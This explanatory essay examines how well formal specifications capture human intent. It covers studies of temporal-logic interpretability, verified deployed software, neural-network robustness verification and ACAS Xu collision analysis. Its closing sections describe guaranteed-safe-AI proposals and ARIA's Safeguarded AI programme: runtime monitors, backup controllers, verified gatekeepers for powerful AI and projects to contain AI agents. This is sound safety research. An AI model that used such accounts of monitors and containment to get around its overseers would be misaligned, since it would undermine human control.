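Signal temporal logic (STL) adds clock times and measured quantities, so a formula can require a robot to stay below a certain height between two given times. Roboticists often describe such formulas as interpretable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that made similar claims about temporal logic and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors. They then ran a test at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

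Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification that the blue team's plans had to meet. The participant decided whether every such plan would win, some plan could lose, or no plan could meet the specification. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The participants leaned towards that answer. They were right more than half the time about valid specifications, but less than half the time about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan, but a single example doesn't prove that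 a specification is valid.

Translating the formula into English did not significantly affect accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. People more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28), but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Besides reading the specification, a participant has to work out what follows from it and the rules of the game. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, this is deriving the requirement from S and K. A model checker could have done that part if somebody had formalised the game. Siu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students on a verification course interpreted the symbols of Z, another specification language, correctly 89% of the time, but incomplete operations only 63% of the time. People seem to learn the symbols faster than they learn to work out what a specification permits,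 which the owner of a real robot has to do, usually without a formal model of the warehouse.

Training has not yet solved the problem. In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, in which people work through the material themselves. Average accuracy was 65%, higher than in the first experiment, but the training can't explain the increase, because there was no significant difference between participants who had active learning, those who also got feedback and those who had neither.

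These experiments bear on a drawback of expressivity that is separate from computational difficulty. A richer specification can exclude more wrong programs, but its owner may find it harder to understand. For example, a language that can express time may include "until", which people can misread. The direct evidence for this drawback is weak, however. In the capture-the-flag experiment, neither the length of a specification nor the depth of its nesting significantly predicted errors, though there was a slight trend in that direction. The specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, far fewer than a working robot would need, and all were in one language. A better test would give the same people one requirement in both a weak language and a rich one, and compare the number of mistakes.

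### What practitioners say

Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people about proving programs correct with proof assistants or with verifiers such as Dafny. They excluded one interview because the interviewee lacked experience with such proofs. Each interview took about an hour. They asked each person to describe one success and one failure, and to explain how they came up with the specification and made sure of the result. They then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

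The sample leans towards research. Only three of the 30 called themselves software developers or proof engineers, 14 were mostly doctoral students, and 17 helped to develop the tools they used. Still, 27 of the interviews covered projects at companies or with industrial partners.

Several interviewees said the difficulty comes before the proof, in writing the specification. One called transcribing the user's intent the bottleneck. Seven found requirements hard to express formally, and five had trouble choosing a specification strong enough to be worth proving but weak enough to be provable. Eleven thought verification was feasible only where the requirements are well defined. The interviewers had no fixed question on most of these points, so those counts include only people who brought the subject up, and more might have agreed if asked.

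One interviewee said that work remains after a proof is finished, because "you have to know that your specification is good". Brugger and colleagues report modest methods for checking this: reading the specification through without any guide, comparing it with existing documentation, and trying it on concrete test cases. Their examples do not include automatic quality measures such as mutation. One interviewee also found specifications harder to understand than code. De Moura, by contrast, expects people to review a short specification and leave the long program to the machine. A single remark doesn't refute him, but it comes from someone who does this work, and it is consistent with the experiments with temporal logic.

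Chechik, Kang and colleagues write in a seminar report from Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, that researchers understand little about what makes a specification correct or how to check it against a user's intent.

Fifteen of the 29 interviewees also had trouble communicating with people outside verification, and a common workaround was to show them a concrete example or counterexample.

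### Thirty-two systems in use

Some verified software does reach its users, and Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2026) looked for examples in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*. A questionnaire they circulated from December 2020 brought in 20 systems, ten of them relevant. They added others from the literature, from a list of companies that use formal methods, and by following references. By October 2021 they had 65 candidates.

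To stay on the list, a system needed a mathematical proof of properties from its requirements. It also had to be publicly available online, or there had to be strong evidence that several users ran it in production. Thirty-two systems passed, and the article describes 11 of them in detail. Sorting all 32 by the properties the survey lists gives this picture:

| What the developers proved | Systems |
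|---|---|
| Functional correctness (the program computes what its specification says), alone or with other properties | 19 |
| Security, without functional correctness | 6 |
| Translation preserves the meaning of a program | 4 |
| Something else, such as safety or soundness | 3 |

Nineteen of the systems are compilers, libraries or operating systems, where a standard or a programming language already fixes much of what the software must do. Three systems, the conference manager CoCon, the social network CoSMed and the web browser Quark, are closer to everyday use, and the survey lists only security for them. A rule about who may see which data is much easier to state than everything a social network should do. The survey lists liveness for only one of its 32 entries, a control system for Dutch tunnels, and timing for only one, a naval system called SHOLIS.

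The effort ranged from about three person-months for CoCon to 250 person-years for software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, so a team can deploy verified software with far less effort than Sizewell B took. The survey cannot measure how often such projects succeed, because it starts from software in use and leaves out teams that gave up on a proof, dropped verification halfway or never shipped. For proprietary systems, Huang and colleagues often had to rely on the developers' own documents or on interviews with them. The candidates also date from before AI systems began to write large proofs.

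The survey also doesn't cover how teams checked their specifications against what users wanted, which matters more for closing evaluation gaps. Huang and colleagues describe each system under ten headings, from its verified components to the resources it took, but none addresses this. "Functional correctness" in the table therefore means only that a system meets the specification its team wrote. IronFleet's proof would also count as functional correctness, although its specification allowed a server to carry out a request twice.

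### Judging examples

People find examples easier to discuss than formulas, so a tool can ask users about examples without showing them the formula. TiCoder, which asks users about its candidate programs, works this way. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) explain how it chooses its questions.

A language model writes candidate programs and tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. For each test, it counts the programs that pass and the programs that fail, and divides the smaller count by the larger to get a score. It then asks the user about the test with the highest score, discards the programs that disagree with the answer, and repeats. With 12 programs, a test that six pass and six fail scores 6/6 = 1, and either answer eliminates half of the programs. A test that 11 pass and one fails scores 1/11, and one of the two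 possible answers would eliminate only one program.

One request in their paper is for a function that returns true if a text "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder might ask the user whether the function should return true for aa_bb_cc. A user who wants exactly two sequences says no, and then says yes to aa_bb. The request did not specify the number of sequences, and the user settles it without reading any code. Users can also supply part of a precondition by replying that a test makes no sense, such as one that takes the square root of −4.

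The 15 developers who judged AI-written code more accurately with TiCoder also reported significantly less mental effort. For a larger trial, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the developers with a simulated user that answered TiCoder's questions from the reference solution. With at most five questions per problem, the share of problems whose top-ranked program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average across four language models and two sets of Python tasks. The simulated user never misjudges a test, so real users would probably gain less.

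Fakhoury and colleagues concede that the method may not work when users can't judge the tests, for instance when a test needs elaborate preparation. Tests are also at the partial end of Lahiri's spectrum of specifications. Users understand what they approve because each test covers so little, but a program that fits their answers to five questions can still be wrong on other inputs.

### Plain language and a smaller language

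Another remedy keeps the full specification but changes how the user sees it. The tool claimcheck translates formal claims back into plain language so that they can be compared with the original request. This may still work despite the poor results with English text in the capture-the-flag experiment, because comparing two sentences is easier than foreseeing every plan that a rule allows. The greater risk is that the translation is as ambiguous as the request. Greenman and colleagues point out that Red U Green can be translated as "Red is on until Green is on", which is accurate but leaves unclear whether Green must ever come on. A useful translation would add that it must.

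Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, instead made the specification language less expressive on purpose. Their tool is for people who build web applications by prompting an AI and never read the code. One of their examples is a shop where the customer enters a promotional code and presses "Apply". The page announces "Discount applied!", but the total on the screen stays the same. The user can demand the missing behaviour with a constraint of the form

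P(event | action) = 1.

A value of 1 means that the event must happen on every path through the code that the action starts, and 0 means that it must happen on none, so the formula involves no statistics despite its notation. Users click on the button and then on the total instead of typing the formula, and FlowCheck translates their choice into queries for CodeQL, which searches the structure of source code without running it.

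This simplicity limits which behaviours FlowCheck can check. Vir and colleagues listed 34 kinds of constraint that a user might want, and the tool can check 21 fully and eight partly. They also had AI systems build 12 applications and found 23 distinct failures in them, 11 of which the constraints could fully express. FlowCheck traces where a value comes from but not how the program calculates it, so it can't distinguish a 20% discount from a 20% surcharge.

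To evaluate FlowCheck, Vir and colleagues had Claude Code build four applications of 300 to 900 lines, modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack. They wrote 14 to 21 constraints for each and directed an agent to introduce bugs that broke about half of them. FlowCheck flagged all 30 violations with no false alarms. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Pro to look for bugs in the same code, using three prompts each and one run per prompt. The best combination of model and prompt found 26 of the 30, and most found far fewer. Sometimes a model identified the faulty line but dismissed it as intentional.

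That comparison favours FlowCheck, which had the constraints, while the models got at most a list of features and a checklist of edge cases. It shows that the checker works on failures its language can express. It is still unknown whether users would think of the right constraints, because nobody outside the project took part. Vir and colleagues plan a user study.

The paper's example suggests that such a study could produce unexpected results. The constraint for the shop requires the "Apply" button to update the total on every path. Under the paper's translation rules, this includes the path for an invalid code, where the total should stay the same. If a programmer repaired the shop by adding the missing update only for valid codes, it would still fail the check. The language lets users attach a condition to an action, but they would first have to notice that this constraint needs one.

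## Neural networks: proofs about the network and safety of the whole system

Nobody can write the exact postcondition for a camera system that detects pedestrians. The input is a grid of numbers and the output is a label, so a specification would have to define which grids show a pedestrian, in any posture, clothing and light. Engineers train a neural network because they have no such definition. They have labelled photographs, but the labels give the right answer only for those photographs.

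### The same label nearby

Verification researchers usually prove a weaker property, local robustness. Take an image x and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x if it gives the same label to every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel value:

if |x′<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>| ≤ ε for every i, then label(x′) = label(x).

This rules out attacks that change an image too slightly for people to notice but enough to change its label.

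Local robustness is easy to state because it doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, but this also makes it a weak property. A network that labels every image "pedestrian" is robust everywhere. If a network mislabels an image, robustness means that it mislabels the neighbouring images too. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness.

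A robustness proof covers far more images than any test, but those images are all nearly identical. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, each image consists of 3,072 values from 0 to 255. With ε = 2/255, each value can move up or down by at most two steps, so one proof covers up to 5<sup>3072</sup> images, or about 10<sup>2147</sup>. Ten thousand proofs would cover only about one in 10<sup>5247</sup> of all possible images. This fraction overstates how much the proofs miss, because most possible images are noise that no camera would produce. But if a pedestrian in the image takes one step, many pixel values change by more than two, and the proof no longer applies.

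### Proof by splitting

A trained network is a long formula, so a verifier can treat its input as a symbol, as it does for an ordinary program. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum z and output max(0, z). Two of them are enough for the absolute value:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Suppose a verifier has to prove that the sum of two neurons' outputs is at most 1 for every input x from −1 to 1. A quick method tracks the range of each neuron separately. Each neuron outputs between 0 and 1, so the method can only show that the sum is at most 2. The proof fails because the method ignores that the two neurons are never active together. The verifier then splits the range of x at 0. For x from 0 to 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. For x from −1 to 0, the first neuron outputs 0, so the sum is again at most 1.

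If n neurons can each be active or inactive, there may be 2<sup>n</sup> cases to check. The question is decidable for ReLU networks, so the obstacle is computing time. The best tools compute tighter ranges, which reduces the number of splits, and use graphics processors to handle many cases at once.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools did on 3,373 main-track problems. Each problem consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

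That percentage doesn't predict success on a new network, because the people who propose the benchmarks choose the problems, and several of them filtered out the easy ones. The results of α,β-CROWN varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the tool must prove | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | Same label when one or more pixels change slightly | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 |
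| MetaRoom | Same label when the camera moves slightly | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | Same label when pixels change | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| safeNLP | Same class for reworded sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Suitable advice to an aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 186 |

What a tool can prove depends on the type of network as well as its size. VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, though still far smaller than today's large language models. Transformers, the type of network behind those language models, are harder to verify. One proposed benchmark uses image transformers cut down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. These networks label only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

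Another benchmark shows how much computing time proofs take for networks trained specifically to be robust. On each network, the verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

| Images and ε | Correct label | Correct and proved robust | No verdict in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

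In the first row, the network labelled 8,354 images correctly, and the verifier proved robustness for 6,604 of them. It ran out of time on 658 images. Assuming the verifier rejected the mislabelled images at once, some tiny change produces a wrong label for each of the other 1,092 correctly labelled images. The network in the second row, trained for the wider range of changes, is 26 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

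Realistic changes are harder to specify than small changes to pixels. MetaRoom tries to describe the movement of a robot's camera, but the movements it covers are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, far smaller than those of a robot crossing a room.

Some researchers use a second network to generate the realistic changes. One benchmark does this for handwritten digits distorted by shearing. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 64 of its 72 properties and refuted the other eight. The precondition covers every image the generator can produce within set limits, so the generator becomes part of the environment model. The proofs don't show that real distortions look like the generated ones.

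The safeNLP benchmark has a similar gap. One of its two networks recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Researchers collected rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn them into points in a 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box that contains those points. The verifier must prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and it does not check how the language model turns sentences into points. A counterexample may not correspond to any actual sentence.

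The verifiers are also part of the trusted computing base. Eight of the 13 tools gave answers that the organisers counted as wrong, from one by α,β-CROWN to 955 by Agate, an early prototype. Agate's developer traced part of its poor performance to a late bug in how it reported counterexamples, so the totals include errors other than false proofs. Lean produces proofs that an independent program can check. The competition doesn't yet require this of its tools, although Ladner and colleagues name it as a longer-term goal. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, gave no wrong answers in the main track.

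Many of the tools also reason about exact real numbers, while a running network rounds its results, so a proof can fail on the machine for the same kind of reason as the one about Java's absolute-value function. The organisers check counterexamples on one fixed version of the software and acknowledge that a borderline case could come out differently elsewhere.

### Forty-five networks and two aircraft

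Specifications are easier to write when a network's inputs are distances and speeds instead of pixels. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a large table of advice, and researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space.

The system chooses one of the networks every second, based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and both speeds. It recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict.

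In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties of these networks, along with Reluplex, a verifier for checking them. One property, quoted in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022), requires a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Some of the original checks took days and some never finished. VNN-COMP still uses the properties, applying four to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property being checked holds in 139 problems and fails in 47.

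Neither number answers the question of whether the aircraft will collide, because each property concerns a single piece of advice. Bak and Tran therefore analysed the whole loop, in which the advice changes the aircraft's course and the new course changes the next advice. For an aircraft with speed v and heading θ, they assumed that

dx/dt = v cos θ and dy/dt = v sin θ.

Depending on the advice, the protected aircraft flies straight or turns left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The intruder flies straight, and both speeds stay constant. The sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows the advice immediately. An encounter begins with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. It is unsafe if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left.

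Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 groups and computed where the aircraft in each group must have been one second earlier. They ran the networks to check which of those earlier positions would have produced the advice needed to reach the collision, and repeated the step. To keep the number of network runs finite, they rounded the inputs, at first to 500 feet for position and 100 feet per second for speed. Whenever the search reached a legitimate starting position, they replayed the encounter on the original system without rounding.

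They found collisions within a minute, and the original system reproduced them. In one encounter, the aircraft is slow and the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the turn doesn't prevent the collision. In another, a faster intruder approaches from behind. The aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path, but the system orders a turn back into it.

These collisions are compatible with the 139 proofs. An intruder flying at 1,200 feet per second, the highest speed in the model, needs about 51 seconds to cover 60,760 feet, so the system gives roughly 50 pieces of advice in that time. Each piece may satisfy every property written for it while the sequence still leads to a collision. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the properties are part of the specification S and the flight equations are part of the domain knowledge K, but nobody had derived the requirement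 R, that the aircraft stay apart.

Bak and Tran did prove safety under narrower conditions, with the protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies only to a system that rounds its inputs, which a manufacturer would have to build. The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each get 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods can extend the analysis to the time between checks.

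The ideal assumptions make this safety proof less useful in practice, but they make the counterexamples more convincing, because the system fails even with perfect sensors and instant compliance. Random simulation would have missed most of the range of these failures. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. When their vertical separation was shrinking, the same number produced 0.07 on average. In 150 million simulations with shrinking separation, the protected aircraft's highest speed in a collision was 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a case at 964.

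The networks were an early prototype. Designers normally judge a collision-avoidance system by whether it reduces the number of near-collisions overall, so a system can pass and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it. The stricter requirement, that no collision ever happens, cannot be met if a faster intruder deliberately steers towards the aircraft. A realistic requirement must either assume limits on what intruders do or accept a small probability of failure, and both options require a model of how other aircraft fly.

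### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal in this field would require such a model for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. A world model describes the system's environment and how the system's actions affect it. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts a sound upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

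For ACAS Xu, the world model would consist of the flight equations and the assumptions about the intruder, and the specification would be the 500-foot rule. Under the proposal, the environment model is written down rather than left as a background assumption, so critics who doubt the guarantee can examine the model and point to a specific assumption, such as that intruders fly straight.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't rely on a single correct model. Their definition allows a set of models or a probability distribution over models. They also want the world model to be conservative where feasible, so that it allows everything the real environment can do and perhaps more. Write T<sub>real</sub> for everything that can happen in reality, T<sub>model</sub> for everything the model allows, and P for the safe outcomes. The system is safe if

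T<sub>real</sub> ⊆ T<sub>model</sub> ⊆ P.

The verifier proves the second inclusion, but only evidence about the world can support the first. A more permissive model makes the first more likely to hold and the second harder to prove. If the model lets the intruder make any manoeuvre at any speed, it allows collisions that no advice could prevent, so the second inclusion is false. Engineers need a model that satisfies the first inclusion and still allows a proof of the second, but such a model may not exist.

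Probabilities help to express this uncertainty but don't remove it. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most p if one of the models is right, and experts estimate a probability q that none of them is. The overall probability of harm is then at most

(1 − q)p + q.

If p is one in a million and q is 1%, the limit is just over 1%. Nearly all of it comes from q, which a better proof cannot reduce.

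*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a research programme based on this approach, includes further protection for when the model is wrong. A monitor would compare incoming observations with the model while the system runs, and a backup controller could take over. For ACAS Xu, the monitor could detect that an intruder had started to turn. That would help only if the backup still had time to move the aircraft out of danger, and establishing that also requires a model.

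### Can anyone build the world model?

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he expects that models and starting data would rarely be accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world. He adds that engineers have understood these practical limits for decades.

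In the aircraft example, a small error in the starting data grows with distance. If a sensor misjudges the intruder's heading by one degree, the predicted position is off by about 1,060 feet after 60,760 feet of flight, about twice the 500-foot limit. ACAS Xu can correct the error because it measures again every second, but an AI system that plans a single irreversible action can't make corrections this way.

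Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer the point about incomplete rules. They write that a world model need not be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system. For example, an engineer who wants to keep a tank from bursting needs an upper limit on the pressure, not a theory of every reaction inside. Measurements can support such a limit even where the chemistry is poorly understood.

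This reply works where people know a useful limit. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds gives biological harm as an example where they don't. A guarantee against it would need a model of how molecules affect the human body, which he describes as a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He notes that researchers don't know what much of human RNA does, and that the model would have to include quantum chemistry. A conservative model would have to treat any poorly understood molecule as possibly lethal, which would rule out most useful research.

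Supporters of formal methods reply that AI systems are rapidly getting better at mathematics, so the slow adoption of proof in the past is a poor guide to the future. This answers doubts about the verifier well, and AI may also help write world models. But finding out what an unknown molecule does takes experiments, which faster proofs do not replace. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger against a general guarantee that an AI system will do no harm than against a guarantee about a particular machine with well-understood physics.

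Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks building verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. This objection would apply even if every proof and world model were correct, because developers could still choose to build systems without guarantees.

### ARIA's change of course

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched and first directed. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) described nine teams working on quantitative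 guarantees for safety-critical uses.

ARIA then dropped large parts of this plan. In late 2025, it cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme's tools. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that he would probably have selected no team, because he expected general-purpose AI to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to the tools themselves. It later cancelled a second round of funding for applications in the physical world and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

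Software security needs a much smaller world model. A proof that a program never reads outside its memory depends on assumptions about the compiler and the processor, but not about microbes or other pilots. ARIA doesn't give this as its reason, citing instead the speed of AI progress and the urgency of better cyber defence. Either way, success in cybersecurity would not show that Dickson is wrong about the physical world.

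The existing projects on physical applications continue to their scheduled end. Preparing for a proof in these projects can take a lot of work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one team, working on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry while building its models.

In support of the new direction, Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA is now backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027, and its account of the work lists no finished system verified under the programme.

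Ammann expects that, as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will still have to audit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Cybersecurity Solicitation* (2026) promises proof that a system's behaviour stays within its specification. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice about the same funding, says that a separate team will also attack each verified system. That team can look for faults in the specification and the environment model as well as in the code.
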